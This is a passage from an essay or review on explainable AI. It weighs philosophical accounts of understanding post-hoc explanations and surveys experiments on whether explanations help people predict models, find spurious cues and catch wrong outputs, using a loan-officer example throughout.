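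In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) treated these as levels of the same kind of understanding. He argued that people can't make sense of a single output without at least an approximate picture of the whole model. He later used an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt, in *Axe the X in XAI*, that makes this plausible. A student has learned that carbon dioxide causes global warming and gives the right answer in an exam. But she doesn't understand global warming until she grasps how the gas warms the planet, which requires some model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect. Similarly, an officer who reads "postcode not prosperous" on her screen knows what caused the refusal, but not why a steady income wasn't enough.

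People can also know what a thing does without knowing how it works, as most do with a microwave oven. This is functional understanding, and the officer has some of it once she knows that the score estimates whether an applicant will repay. Páez thought it fell well short of what explainable AI was meant to achieve, but some later defenders of post-hoc explanations accept it as enough.

### Truths and useful falsehoods

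On a factive view, a person understands something only if the account she relies on is true. The usual argument is that discarded theories would otherwise count as explanations. Chemists once explained fire by phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things gave off. Phlogiston does not exist, so it seems wrong to say they understood fire.

Moderate factivists require only the central claims to be true. The philosopher Catherine Elgin goes further and holds that science needs some falsehoods, which she calls "felicitous". The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas molecules as if they took up almost no room and never attracted one another. No such molecules exist, but the law gives nearly the right pressure under ordinary conditions. It also shows that the attraction between molecules makes little difference under those conditions.

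Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher think opaque models don't need this allowance. They argue that a complete list of a network's weights, together with the input, explains the output, because a very long explanation is still an explanation. Páez replies that the list doesn't show how the weights bear on features such as income, and that nobody can verify which weights produced the output. The point about verification is weak, since a bank's engineers can read every weight in their own model. The point about features is better, but it shows only that the list is useless to a reader, and the list could still be true.

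*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) borrows what Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz call the factivity dilemma, which holds that an account of a deep network is either accurate and too complex to use, or simple enough to use and partly false. The dilemma is convincing for the network as a whole but less convincing for one refusal, because a counterfactual can be both short and exactly true. So even a strict factivist can allow that the officer has a true account of why the model refused the applicant, although the dilemma still threatens her understanding of the model.

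### Understanding as an ability

Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, whom Páez follows, define understanding as the ability to answer what-if questions correctly. Someone who understands a system can say what would have happened if things had been different, and how to bring about a change she wants. We can test for this ability, whereas describing understanding as "grasping" something, as philosophers often do, doesn't help us find out whether a person understands it. De Regt also regards understanding as a skill in using what one knows. Ylikoski concludes that we should judge a person's understanding by her performance, not by guesses about what is in her head or by her feeling of having understood.

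For the officer, the questions might be these. Would the applicant who scored 0.3 have got the loan with a prosperous postcode? Would someone with that postcode and no steady income get one? If the bank lowered its threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, who else would get a loan? (The answers are yes, no and nobody.)

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski combine this account with factivity, while de Regt asks only that a theory be intelligible, consistent and in agreement with observation. Páez sides with de Regt, partly because nobody can check many of the what-if claims that people make. That is a fair point about the climate, which nobody can rerun with less carbon dioxide, but it is weaker for a lending model, because the bank can enter any altered application and see the score. We can therefore require the officer's answers to be true while leaving open whether the picture she derives them from must also be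 true.

She must also be able to answer without running the model, because by running it she could get every answer right without understanding it.

### The rationalisation objection

Critics say that a post-hoc explanation only rationalises the output, much as a person may invent a respectable reason for something done on impulse. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, report Babic and colleagues' charge that such explanations are "fool's gold" and provide only "ersatz" understanding. The objection is harder to answer when it claims less:

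1. The explanation is a second model, which computes something different from the opaque one.
2. It disagrees with the opaque model about some inputs.
3. An account that differs in both respects probably gives people too little understanding for the purpose it is meant to serve.

If all three claims are true, the officer may have some real understanding of the model, but not enough to decide about loans. The first two claims are clearly true of LIME, but the third is disputed.

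Rudin argued that because a copy must be wrong somewhere, it can leave people unable to trust the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. If people can't tell when it is wrong, they can't trust the explanation, and so they can't trust the model either.

A high rate of agreement can be misleading, because it depends on which applicants are counted. Suppose again that 1% of the bank's applicants have only one of the two features, and that half of those have the postcode. The rule "approve everyone with a prosperous postcode" then agrees with the lending model on 99.5% of applicants, but it is wrong about every applicant who has the postcode without the income. An officer is most likely to want an explanation for these unusual cases.

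However, the last step of the argument is too strong. A bad explanation doesn't make the scores less accurate, and the bank can check them against repayments without explaining any of them.

Rudin also complained that explanations leave out too much. In one of her examples, two saliency maps of the same photograph of a dog look almost identical, though one is for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Both maps may correctly mark the pixels that affected the network, but a person who studies them can't say why it preferred either label. If understanding is an ability, a true explanation can fail as badly as a false one.

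She proposed calling such accounts "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, which would be more accurate for many of them. But people might still learn how a model behaves from a summary of its predictions, so the new name doesn't settle whether people can understand the model that way.

### From explanation to successful use

Páez gave three reasons for making understanding, rather than explanation, the aim of the field. First, he thought true explanations of opaque models are mostly out of reach, while understanding tolerates some falsehood. Second, understanding depends on the person. Nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer to become a computer scientist, so they need different accounts from the ones engineers build for themselves. Third, trust involves a decision to act, so it depends on people's goals and willingness to take risks. Two parole officers with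 the same explanation could reasonably differ about whether to rely on a score.

In the later chapter, Páez says this understanding consists in identifying the parts of a model and how they depend on one another, well enough to use that knowledge. A person might use it to predict outputs, repair or improve the model, profit from it, or game it. There is no single measure of success, because an engineer and a loan officer need to do different things.

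He thinks a simplified copy of the whole model, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, serves this purpose best. The reader can follow another branch of the tree to see what would have happened in a different case. A counterfactual for one applicant shows her how to change the output but not why it changes. Páez quotes Stefan Buijsman's view that a counterfactual helps only when it suggests a reasonable generalisation. The officer makes a wrong generalisation if he concludes from one refusal that a good postcode is enough.

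However, his main example, a set of short decision lists for estimating stroke risk, doesn't support him. The lists performed about as well as some opaque methods, but they predicted strokes directly from patients' data rather than copying an opaque model. Rudin helped develop them, and they are better evidence for her alternative.

Usefulness also needs a limit, or any story that people like would pass. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a paper on identifying fake reviews, contrasts faithful explanations that nobody can use with friendly ones that have little connection to what the model did. On Páez's account, people given a friendly but false story should fail as soon as they have to act in a case where the story and the model differ.

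### Explanations as idealised models

Oh and Jin take the idea of an explanation as a model of a model from the philosopher Will Fleisher, who answers the rationalisation objection by comparing LIME to the idealised models of science. For example, biologists have used a model with an infinite population and asexual reproduction to explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours. Both assumptions are plainly false, but they remove the effects of chance and sexual inheritance so that biologists can see how sharing benefits a bat when others return the favour.

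Fleisher holds that idealisations help people in three ways: they make a model simple enough to follow, mark factors that make no important difference, and isolate the pattern of interest. LIME does all three, since a weighted sum is simple, greyed-out patches mark the parts of an image that hardly mattered, and the method considers only inputs close to the one being explained. The differences between the explanation and the opaque model would then be part of what makes the explanation useful.

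In the lending model, for example, if LIME gives all four rows equal weight, its weighted sum starts at −0.025 and adds 0.45 for a steady income and 0.35 for a prosperous postcode.

| Applicant | Model's score | Weighted sum | Model approves at 0.5 | Sum predicts approval at 0.5 | Model approves at 0.4 | Sum predicts approval at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.1 | −0.025 | No | No | No | No |
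| Income only | 0.3 | 0.425 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Postcode only | 0.2 | 0.325 | No | No | No | No |
| Both features | 0.9 | 0.775 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The approximation gets every decision right at the bank's threshold of 0.5, even though each of its scores is off by 0.125. An officer who uses the weighted sum can predict the model's decision about anyone, so the third claim of the rationalisation objection isn't true in general.

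The success is fragile. If the bank lowers its threshold to 0.4, the officer will expect the applicant who has only a steady income to get a loan, but the model will still refuse him. If someone asks her how much a prosperous postcode adds to the score, she will wrongly say 0.35. It adds 0.1 for an applicant without a steady income and 0.6 for an applicant with one.

A physicist using the ideal gas law is better placed than the officer, because she knows that the law fails at high pressures, has a more accurate equation for those conditions, and recognises that a molecule of no size is a fiction. The officer gets no list of the conditions under which her explanation fails, and she may take a bar of length zero to mean that the model ignores the feature altogether. Fleisher concedes that explanation methods often disagree and that many present uses may lack good support. His argument removes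 an objection in principle, but each explanation still needs its own justification.

### Knowing where an approximation fails

In 2024, the philosopher Emily Sullivan tried to distinguish idealisations from deceptive explanations. Oh and Jin cite her for the point that an explanation can be false and still have value. Something other than falsehood must therefore distinguish the two, and the weighted sum suggests what it is.

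Suppose the bank tells its officers that the bars predict decisions correctly at a threshold of 0.5 but are unreliable for scores and for other thresholds. The officers then have an idealisation they can use. If the bank instead shows them the same bars without comment and lowers the threshold a year later, they will make confident mistakes, even if nobody meant to deceive them. The numbers are equally false in both cases, but the cases differ in whether the officers know where the approximation departs from the model and whether the departure matters for what they are doing.

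Oh calls the knowledge that the officers need "awareness of departure", a term from the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig. Without it, they may still come to no harm if the errors never affect their decisions. If they know about an error that does affect decisions, they can manage it by running the model to check those cases. Errors are dangerous when they affect decisions and nobody has noticed them.

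Rudin's argument about trust depends on the same condition, since she objects that people can't tell which explanations are wrong. She and the defenders of approximation therefore agree on much of the issue, but they disagree about whether anyone can meet the condition for a real opaque model in a high-stakes decision.

There are reasons to doubt that an approximation can supply this understanding. An analyst can compare an approximation with the model on every applicant in the bank's records, but the records may contain hardly anyone with an unusual combination of features. LIME fits a new weighted sum for each applicant, so the conditions under which the sum holds also change from case to case. Proofs by Shahaf Bassan, Federico Adolfi and their colleagues, which Oh also cites, show that for most non-trivial models, finding an explanation that is both simple and faithful is so hard that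 no known method can guarantee one in reasonable time.

These proofs concern general guarantees, and a bank may need much less. If officers only have to know what happens when income or savings change modestly, an analyst can test those changes and state the explanation's limits. Stating the limits of an explanation meant to serve every purpose is much harder.

### A defence from medicine

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations don't reproduce a model's reasoning, but defend them for what they let doctors do. A doctor who can predict how the output would change with a patient's data has functional understanding of the system and, they argue, some causal understanding too. This helps her judge how much weight to give the output. They also cite evidence that saliency maps helped radiologists work more accurately.

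They add that an explanation can help a doctor justify her own decision, especially if she also has what other writers call an institutional explanation, an account of who designed the system, what they did to prevent bias and how they worked with its users. But a reason can be a good justification without being the real one. In an example from Hatherley and colleagues, a manager rejects a technical improvement, saying there is no money for it. That is true, but he is really worried about his own role. His colleagues can't rely on his stated reason when they plan, because he would reject the proposal again even if the money became available. Asking what he would do if there were money would expose the difference, and a similar what-if question would do the same for a bank's explanation of a refusal.

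Like Lipton, Hatherley and colleagues point out that experts' own explanations may not match their reasoning, and they ask why post-hoc explanations should meet a higher standard. The comparison shows that people give unfaithful explanations too, but not that anyone understands a colleague's thinking through them. A doctor may trust a colleague because of his record, and she could trust a model for the same reason, without any explanation.

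Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, discuss a view of this kind called computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing a model's output if the model is reliable, and evidence of reliability includes tests, past performance and expert knowledge. They note that the view leaves open how to weigh such evidence and over what range of cases a given model is reliable. A model can fail outside that range, as one neural network in a climate model did when sea-surface temperatures rose more than 4 degrees beyond its training conditions. A good record therefore justifies the officer's belief in a score only for applicants sufficiently like those in the record, and she may need some understanding of the model to know which applicants those are.

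Hatherley and colleagues argue that opacity poses several problems with no single solution. Doctors need to justify accepting an output, detect discrimination, and resolve conflicts between their judgement and the system's output. An explanation may help with one of these tasks and not the others. This makes the defence more credible, but it also means success at one task is not evidence of understanding in general.

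### A defence from science, and its limit

Scientists often want to use a model to learn about the world, which is more ambitious than learning about the model itself. Oh argues that post-hoc explanations can help if scientists meet two conditions. They must combine the explanation with knowledge of the subject and test it against new evidence, which he calls mediated understanding. They must also state the limits within which they take the explanation to be true, which he calls bounded factivity.

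His case is a study of type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on images of pancreatic tissue. The best model relied on nerve tissue and on two kinds of hormone-producing cell other than beta cells. This was surprising because research on the disease had centred on beta cells, which make insulin. Klein and colleagues used attributions to find features worth measuring, such as how far fat cells are from the islets (the clusters of hormone-producing cells). They then tested these measurements statistically, allowing for age, sex and body mass index. Fat cells were significantly closer to the islets in people with diabetes.

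The researchers used the explanation to decide where to look, and the measurements supported the finding. If the attribution had been wrong, they would have found out after some wasted work. A loan officer usually acts on the explanation at once, without a second test to correct it, so the success of the diabetes study doesn't carry over to her. Oh acknowledges that his argument rests on one case and that he hasn't turned bounded factivity into measurable criteria.

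Oh and Jin later set a stricter limit on what scientists can infer. They argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation can't by themselves show how the world works, however good both become, because tests of these qualities don't compare how the model works with how the world works. Reliability tests compare the model's predictions with what happens, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model.

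In one case, networks detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays partly by using the markers that show left and right. Researchers swapped the markers between images and found that this changed the output far more than swapping random patches, which confirmed that the networks used the markers, as the saliency maps had indicated. The markers had nothing to do with the disease, but they helped the networks tell infected patients from healthy ones because the two groups' images came from different sources. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

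Tests at new hospitals expose such a shortcut only if it fails there. If sick patients everywhere lay on the table differently from healthy ones, a network that relied on posture would pass every test on ordinary images. To discover what it used, someone would have to add signs of disease to an image without changing the posture, or find a ward where everyone lies the same way. Both require knowledge about patients that neither the model nor its explanation contains.

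Oh and Jin's final case also removes the shortcut. Two models give the right output for every possible input, but one works the way the phenomenon does and the other reaches the same outputs by a different process. Each can have a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist who knows only that her model is reliable and its explanation is faithful can't tell which of the two she has. If she concludes that the phenomenon works the way her model does and is right, she is right by luck.

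Oh and Jin argue that if developers allowed only models built on the correct causal structure, the developers would be supplying that structure themselves, from evidence outside the model. They still allow that explanations can suggest hypotheses if scientists have independent reasons to take the suggestions seriously or can test them, and the diabetes study is such a case.

The argument doesn't prevent the officer from understanding the lending model. It limits only what she can conclude from the model about borrowers.

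### What people who understand should be able to do

Each of these positions makes a prediction about people, except for the claim about science, which also needs tests on the phenomenon.

| Claim about an explanation | What to expect if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It gives understanding of one output | People can say which changes to this case would have altered the output | They name changes that would have made no difference |
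| It gives understanding of the model | People can predict outputs for unfamiliar combinations of features | They predict no better than people without the explanation |
| It supports successful use | People can obtain a desired output, or find and repair a fault | They can repeat the explanation but not act on it |
| It is a useful idealisation | People predict well where the approximation holds, and grow cautious where it fails | They are equally confident in both places |
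| It is a mere rationalisation | People feel that they understand, but their predictions don't improve enough for the task | They predict well enough for the task |
| It helps scientists learn about the world | It leads them to hypotheses that survive new tests | Its suggestions do no better than guesses |

If an experimenter asks only about applicants who have both a prosperous postcode and a steady income, or neither, the rule "approve everyone with a prosperous postcode" will look like a perfect explanation. To find out whether the rule has misled people, she has to include an applicant with the postcode but no steady income. She should also ask people how confident they are, since an officer who says she doesn't know can still look at the application more closely.

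Better decisions are a less direct sign of understanding. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures explanations by how much they could improve a decision, and applies this measure to two earlier experiments. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, and all three kinds of explanation helped them. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and most of the explanations added almost nothing to what they could already do themselves. So if decisions don't improve, people may have needed no help, and the result is little evidence of whether they understood the model. Better decisions don't prove understanding either, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted punctuation marks shows. Experimenters who want to know whether people understand a model also have to ask them what it would do with other inputs.

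## Whether explanations let people predict a model or find its flaws

Researchers usually test whether people understand a model by asking them to predict its outputs. In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, she sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. The loan officer does forward simulation when predicting the model's decision on a new applicant with a prosperous postcode but no steady income, and counterfactual simulation when predicting whether the model would approve a refused applicant if he moved. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to test explanations of language models.

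### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

A forward test doesn't show understanding if people can read the output off the explanation. Suppose the screen shows a starting score of 0.1 and bars of +0.45 and +0.35. The officer can add them up to 0.9 and correctly predict an approval without knowing how the model treats anyone else. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, pointed out that three earlier studies had tested people on the same cases that the explanations described. Hase and Bansal instead taught people with explanations of some cases and tested them on others. In a counterfactual test, the explanation can stay on the screen because it describes the original input, whose output the person already knows.

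People can also predict a model's outputs from their own knowledge of the subject. If a model usually classifies film reviews correctly, anyone who understands the reviews will predict most of its outputs. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, so that someone who always gave the true answer would do no better than chance.

### Predicting reviews, incomes and photographs

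Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics and collected 2,166 predictions from them. One model labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and another estimated from census records whether people earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again.

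On census records, students predicted about 71% of outputs correctly without explanations, and LIME raised this by 11 percentage points, give or take 9. On film reviews, they predicted 63% correctly without explanations, and no method made a statistically significant difference. Explanations that compared a case with a typical one raised accuracy by 9.5 points in counterfactual tests but did not help in forward tests. That method used a network built to classify by resemblance to stored cases, so it was not strictly post hoc. Combining several explanations produced no clear gain.

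These two gains were the only significant ones among 20 overlapping comparisons, and about one in 20 would be significant by chance. Colin, Fel and colleagues also objected in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) that people who always see the explanations second may improve through practice.

In one failure that Hase and Bansal report, the explanations didn't show how changing a few words would affect the model's output. The model had judged a review positive. A method called Anchor, which looks for conditions that nearly guarantee the same output, gave the single word "bittersweet" as its condition. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule doesn't cover reviews without "bittersweet", and LIME's tiny weights for the changed words suggested that the output would stay the same. The output switched to negative, and only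 7 of 13 predictions were right.

Colin and colleagues put each person in only one condition and hid the explanations during the test. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed results from about 240 for each of three tasks. In each of three rounds, people studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new ones. Some saw no explanation, and others saw a map made without the model, to check whether any map would help by making people pay more attention. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last round.

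| Explanation during study | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Map made without the model | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Plain gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

The husky model used the background, such as snow or grass. Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a method that covers parts of the image significantly helped people predict it. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients significantly helped with the leaves, but no method helped with the foxes.

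Colin and colleagues suggest that a saliency map shows people where to look but not which features there the model uses. People can guess the rule once they notice that the map marks snow, but if it marks the ears of both kinds of fox, they still don't know what about the ears matters. Consistent with this, maps helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. The explanation is plausible but not established, because the study included only three tasks. It also found that methods with better scores on a common removal test were not more useful to people.

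### How people reason from the bars

After their interviews with students, Bin Rawshan and colleagues ran an online experiment with 335 people. The models used five features to classify wines, forests or people's incomes. One group saw signed attributions, another saw only how important each feature was, and a third saw no explanations. After ten practice cases, everyone predicted outputs for new cases, and the first two groups did this both with and without explanations on the screen.

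People who had practised with explanations generally did better than the third group even after the explanations were removed, though which differences were significant varied between datasets. This is better evidence of understanding than their success while signed attributions were on the screen, when they could get the answer by adding up the attributions.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted a model of each reasoning strategy to people's answers to find out how they had reached them. Leaving aside the 14% whose answers looked random, adding up the bars was the best-fitting strategy for everyone who could see signed attributions. Without the bars, it fit best in only 32% to 65% of sessions, depending on the dataset. In the other sessions, people seemed to watch a few features and ignore the rest, much like those who had never seen an explanation.

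Importance scores without signs led to more varied strategies. In 22% to 35% of sessions, people appeared to ignore the scores. A few treated the scores as facts about the case. One student in the interviews classified a wine as the first type whenever "Vinegar Taint" had a higher importance score than alcohol. This rule is unreliable because a feature's importance depends on its value.

The experiment probably makes the explanations look somewhat better than they are, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 165 people who failed questions about how to read the screen. Some of a bank's officers might also misread it.

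### Feeling that one understands

Hase and Bansal's students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model had given its output. Higher ratings did not reliably go with more accurate predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The students gave the combined explanations some of the highest ratings, although those explanations had not clearly improved their predictions.

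Psychologists had already found a similar gap outside computing. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how things such as tides and rainbows work, but rate their understanding lower once they have to explain them. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, calls the tendency pervasive, especially for knowledge of causes. It is weaker for facts such as the names of capitals, where people can easily tell whether they know the answer. One suggested cause is that people who can name a system's parts assume they know how the whole works.

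Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in people using Shapley values, which show how each feature affected a prediction but not how the features combine. Participants acted as private lenders and explored a table of loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default and coloured cells showing the Shapley values for seven features. A supervisor guided 40 participants by video, and 107 worked alone online. They rated their understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features and 7 meant also knowing how they interact.

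| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their own results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Writing an account of the model significantly lowered the ratings only in the supervised group, which had spent more time on it. Taking the prediction test did not lower them in either group. Most of the online participants lowered their ratings only when they saw how many answers they got wrong. So an officer could rely on a false belief about a model for months without noticing, unless someone shows her where her predictions fail.

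Participants in Chromik and colleagues' study answered more questions correctly than expected from guessing. On average, the supervised group got 2.85 of eight right and the online group 2.66, against 1.86 by chance. But the researchers didn't test anyone before showing the explanations, so we can't tell from the scores how much the explanations contributed. Some of the overconfidence also came before the explanations, since online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing only the predictions.

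Six participants thought aloud as they worked. They all noticed that features interacted but often misjudged how much this mattered. Some remembered striking cases as general rules, such as that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, had also contributed.

### Finding a flaw

People may be able to find a fault in a model without being able to predict its behavior in general. The best-known successes of post-hoc explanations involve finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on biased pictures of wolves and huskies, and LIME explanations helped people notice that it relied on snow. Saliency maps similarly pointed researchers to the X-ray markers in the COVID-19 case.

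In these cases, the people looking at the explanations could see the cue and recognise it as irrelevant. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when nobody suspects the cue. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images made it choose that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

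When Adebayo and colleagues gave a faulty model an image with the tag, the saliency maps usually marked the tag, but none of the methods reliably revealed the blur. The maps also marked the tag for sound models, which did not rely on it. On dog photographs, the researchers scored how closely each map resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 for a perfect match. The maps scored 0.71 to 0.88 for faulty models and 0.73 to 0.81 for sound ones, so a marked tag was poor evidence that the model relied on it.

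They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. A rating of 1 meant definitely not and 5 meant definitely. Some participants had a warning that the model might rely on irrelevant cues. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
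|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how strongly a model's prediction of a class depends on something the user has named and illustrated with examples, such as a hospital tag. Only people who had both these scores and the warning rejected the faulty model. Among people without a warning, explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3. But a rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from using the model, and people who saw influential training images were just as lukewarm about the sound model.

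*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a more optimistic view, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explainer reveal them. The score can identify promising methods, but people still have to notice what the explanation reveals.

### Data scientists and their own tools

Experts have this problem too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model and a tool for inspecting it. Five used SHAP, and six used a readable additive model. The model they inspected was trained on census data in which the researchers had hidden several common faults. For example, the researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with the average, 38, which made the predictions jump at that age.

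| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| Ages filled in with the average | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped arbitrarily | 3 of 11 |

Most participants missed the faults even though the questions directed them to the relevant features, for instance by asking how age was related to income. Ten of the 11 did recognise that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, but they could have worked that out without the tool.

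In this study and a survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues found that few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and produced charts. Participants also leaned towards deploying the model after noticing something suspicious, and even when the researchers had altered the explanations so that they made no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less. Some participants had a readable model, so replacing opaque models with readable ones would not by itself prevent such mistakes.

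### Where explanations made a difference

Explanations helped most when they pointed to a rule that people could easily put into words, such as "snow means wolf". Signed attributions also helped people predict models of tabular data, in Hase and Bansal's tests with LIME and in the more recent online experiment. But no type of explanation helped in every task. Grad-CAM, for example, was the most useful type for huskies and wolves but did not significantly help with leaves. Whether people found faults depended heavily on whether they already had a suspicion to test. A bank would therefore do better to give its officers a list of possible faults to check than to show them explanations and hope they notice something odd.

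The failures are weaker evidence than they may seem. Hase and Bansal's estimates were uncertain by about 8 to 13 points either way, so their study could easily have missed a useful gain. Colin and colleagues tested only about 30 people in each condition, for five to eight minutes each. An officer who works with one model for a year and finds out when her predictions are wrong might learn much more.

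But her model may also be much harder to learn. Bin Rawshan and colleagues simulated people using the reasoning strategies they had identified. On the wine data, the simulated people predicted less accurately from memory as the number of features rose to nine. They offer this as a hypothesis to test on real people. In the experiment itself, two strategies based on importance scores worked less well on the wine data than on the other datasets, perhaps because the explanations were additive and the model was not.

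## Whether explanations help people catch wrong outputs

A loan officer who can predict her model's decisions may still not know which of them are wrong. She may foresee that it will refuse every applicant without a steady income, but not know which of those applicants would have repaid. The bank relies on her to catch the model's mistakes, so an explanation should help her tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. Making people more willing to accept outputs reduces underreliance but increases overreliance.

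### How accuracy can hide overreliance

Most experiments report how many decisions people get right, and this number can rise while people catch fewer of the AI's errors. In a hypothetical example, an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases. Each case has only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong output always gives the right one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 68 | 72 |
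| Wrong outputs rejected, of 20 | 10 | 7 |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 78 | 79 |

Without explanations, people accept 85% of the 80 right outputs and 50% of the 20 wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% and 65%. This gives them 79 right decisions instead of 78, but they let through 13 errors instead of 10. They are more willing to accept any output and worse at telling which ones to accept, with the gap between the two rates falling from 35 points to 25. Someone who accepted every output without looking would make 80 right decisions, more than either group.

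In general, for a binary task,

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

where p is the share of the AI's outputs that are right, a is the share of right outputs that people accept, and r is the share of wrong outputs that they reject. The explanations in the example raise a by 0.05 and lower r by 0.15. When p is 0.8, this adds 0.04 to the accuracy and takes away 0.03. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, the same change in behaviour would add 0.03 and take away 0.06. The explanations would then lower accuracy by three points. The two effects cancel out when p is 0.75, so whether these explanations seem to help depends on how good an AI the experimenter happened to choose.

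The two kinds of mistake may also do different amounts of harm. With explanations, people reject 8 right outputs instead of 12, but accept 13 wrong ones instead of 10. The explanations therefore do more harm than good if accepting a wrong output is more than a third worse than rejecting a right one.

### What the pooled experiments show

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 experiments in which people had to classify something correctly, often with an AI's advice. It excludes experiments that asked people to predict the AI's output. Haag measured effects in standard deviations to compare results across tasks.

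In a comparison of 4,589 participants, people who had AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. Most of that gain came from the advice. In a comparison of 7,706 participants, adding explanations to the advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy were 10 percentage points, that improvement would be 0.9 points.

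Even this may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or excluding participants after the experiment had begun. The less reliable experiments reported larger benefits from adding explanations:

| Risk of bias | Effect of adding explanations to AI advice |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

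Without the high-risk experiments, the average effect was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant, though a small benefit is still quite possible.

The type of explanation made no significant difference, as in the smaller analysis that Haag published in 2024. Between the two analyses, the estimate for counterfactuals fell from 0.17 to −0.02 and the estimate for attributions rose from 0.06 to 0.11, which reversed their order. These averages therefore give a bank little reason to prefer one type.

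These results have the same weakness as accuracy in the invented example, because they mix decisions about right and wrong outputs. An average effect near zero could mean that explanations changed nothing, or that people accepted more right outputs and more wrong ones.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments to see whether people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. Whether the AI's advice came with an explanation made no significant difference. That result comes from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways, so explanations may still have helped on some tasks and harmed on others.

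Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination outperformed both, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by a single research team, who used the same interface for different tasks and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI.

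Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, a loan officer's knowledge of lending may help her catch wrong refusals more than the explanation does.

### Saliency maps and wrong advice

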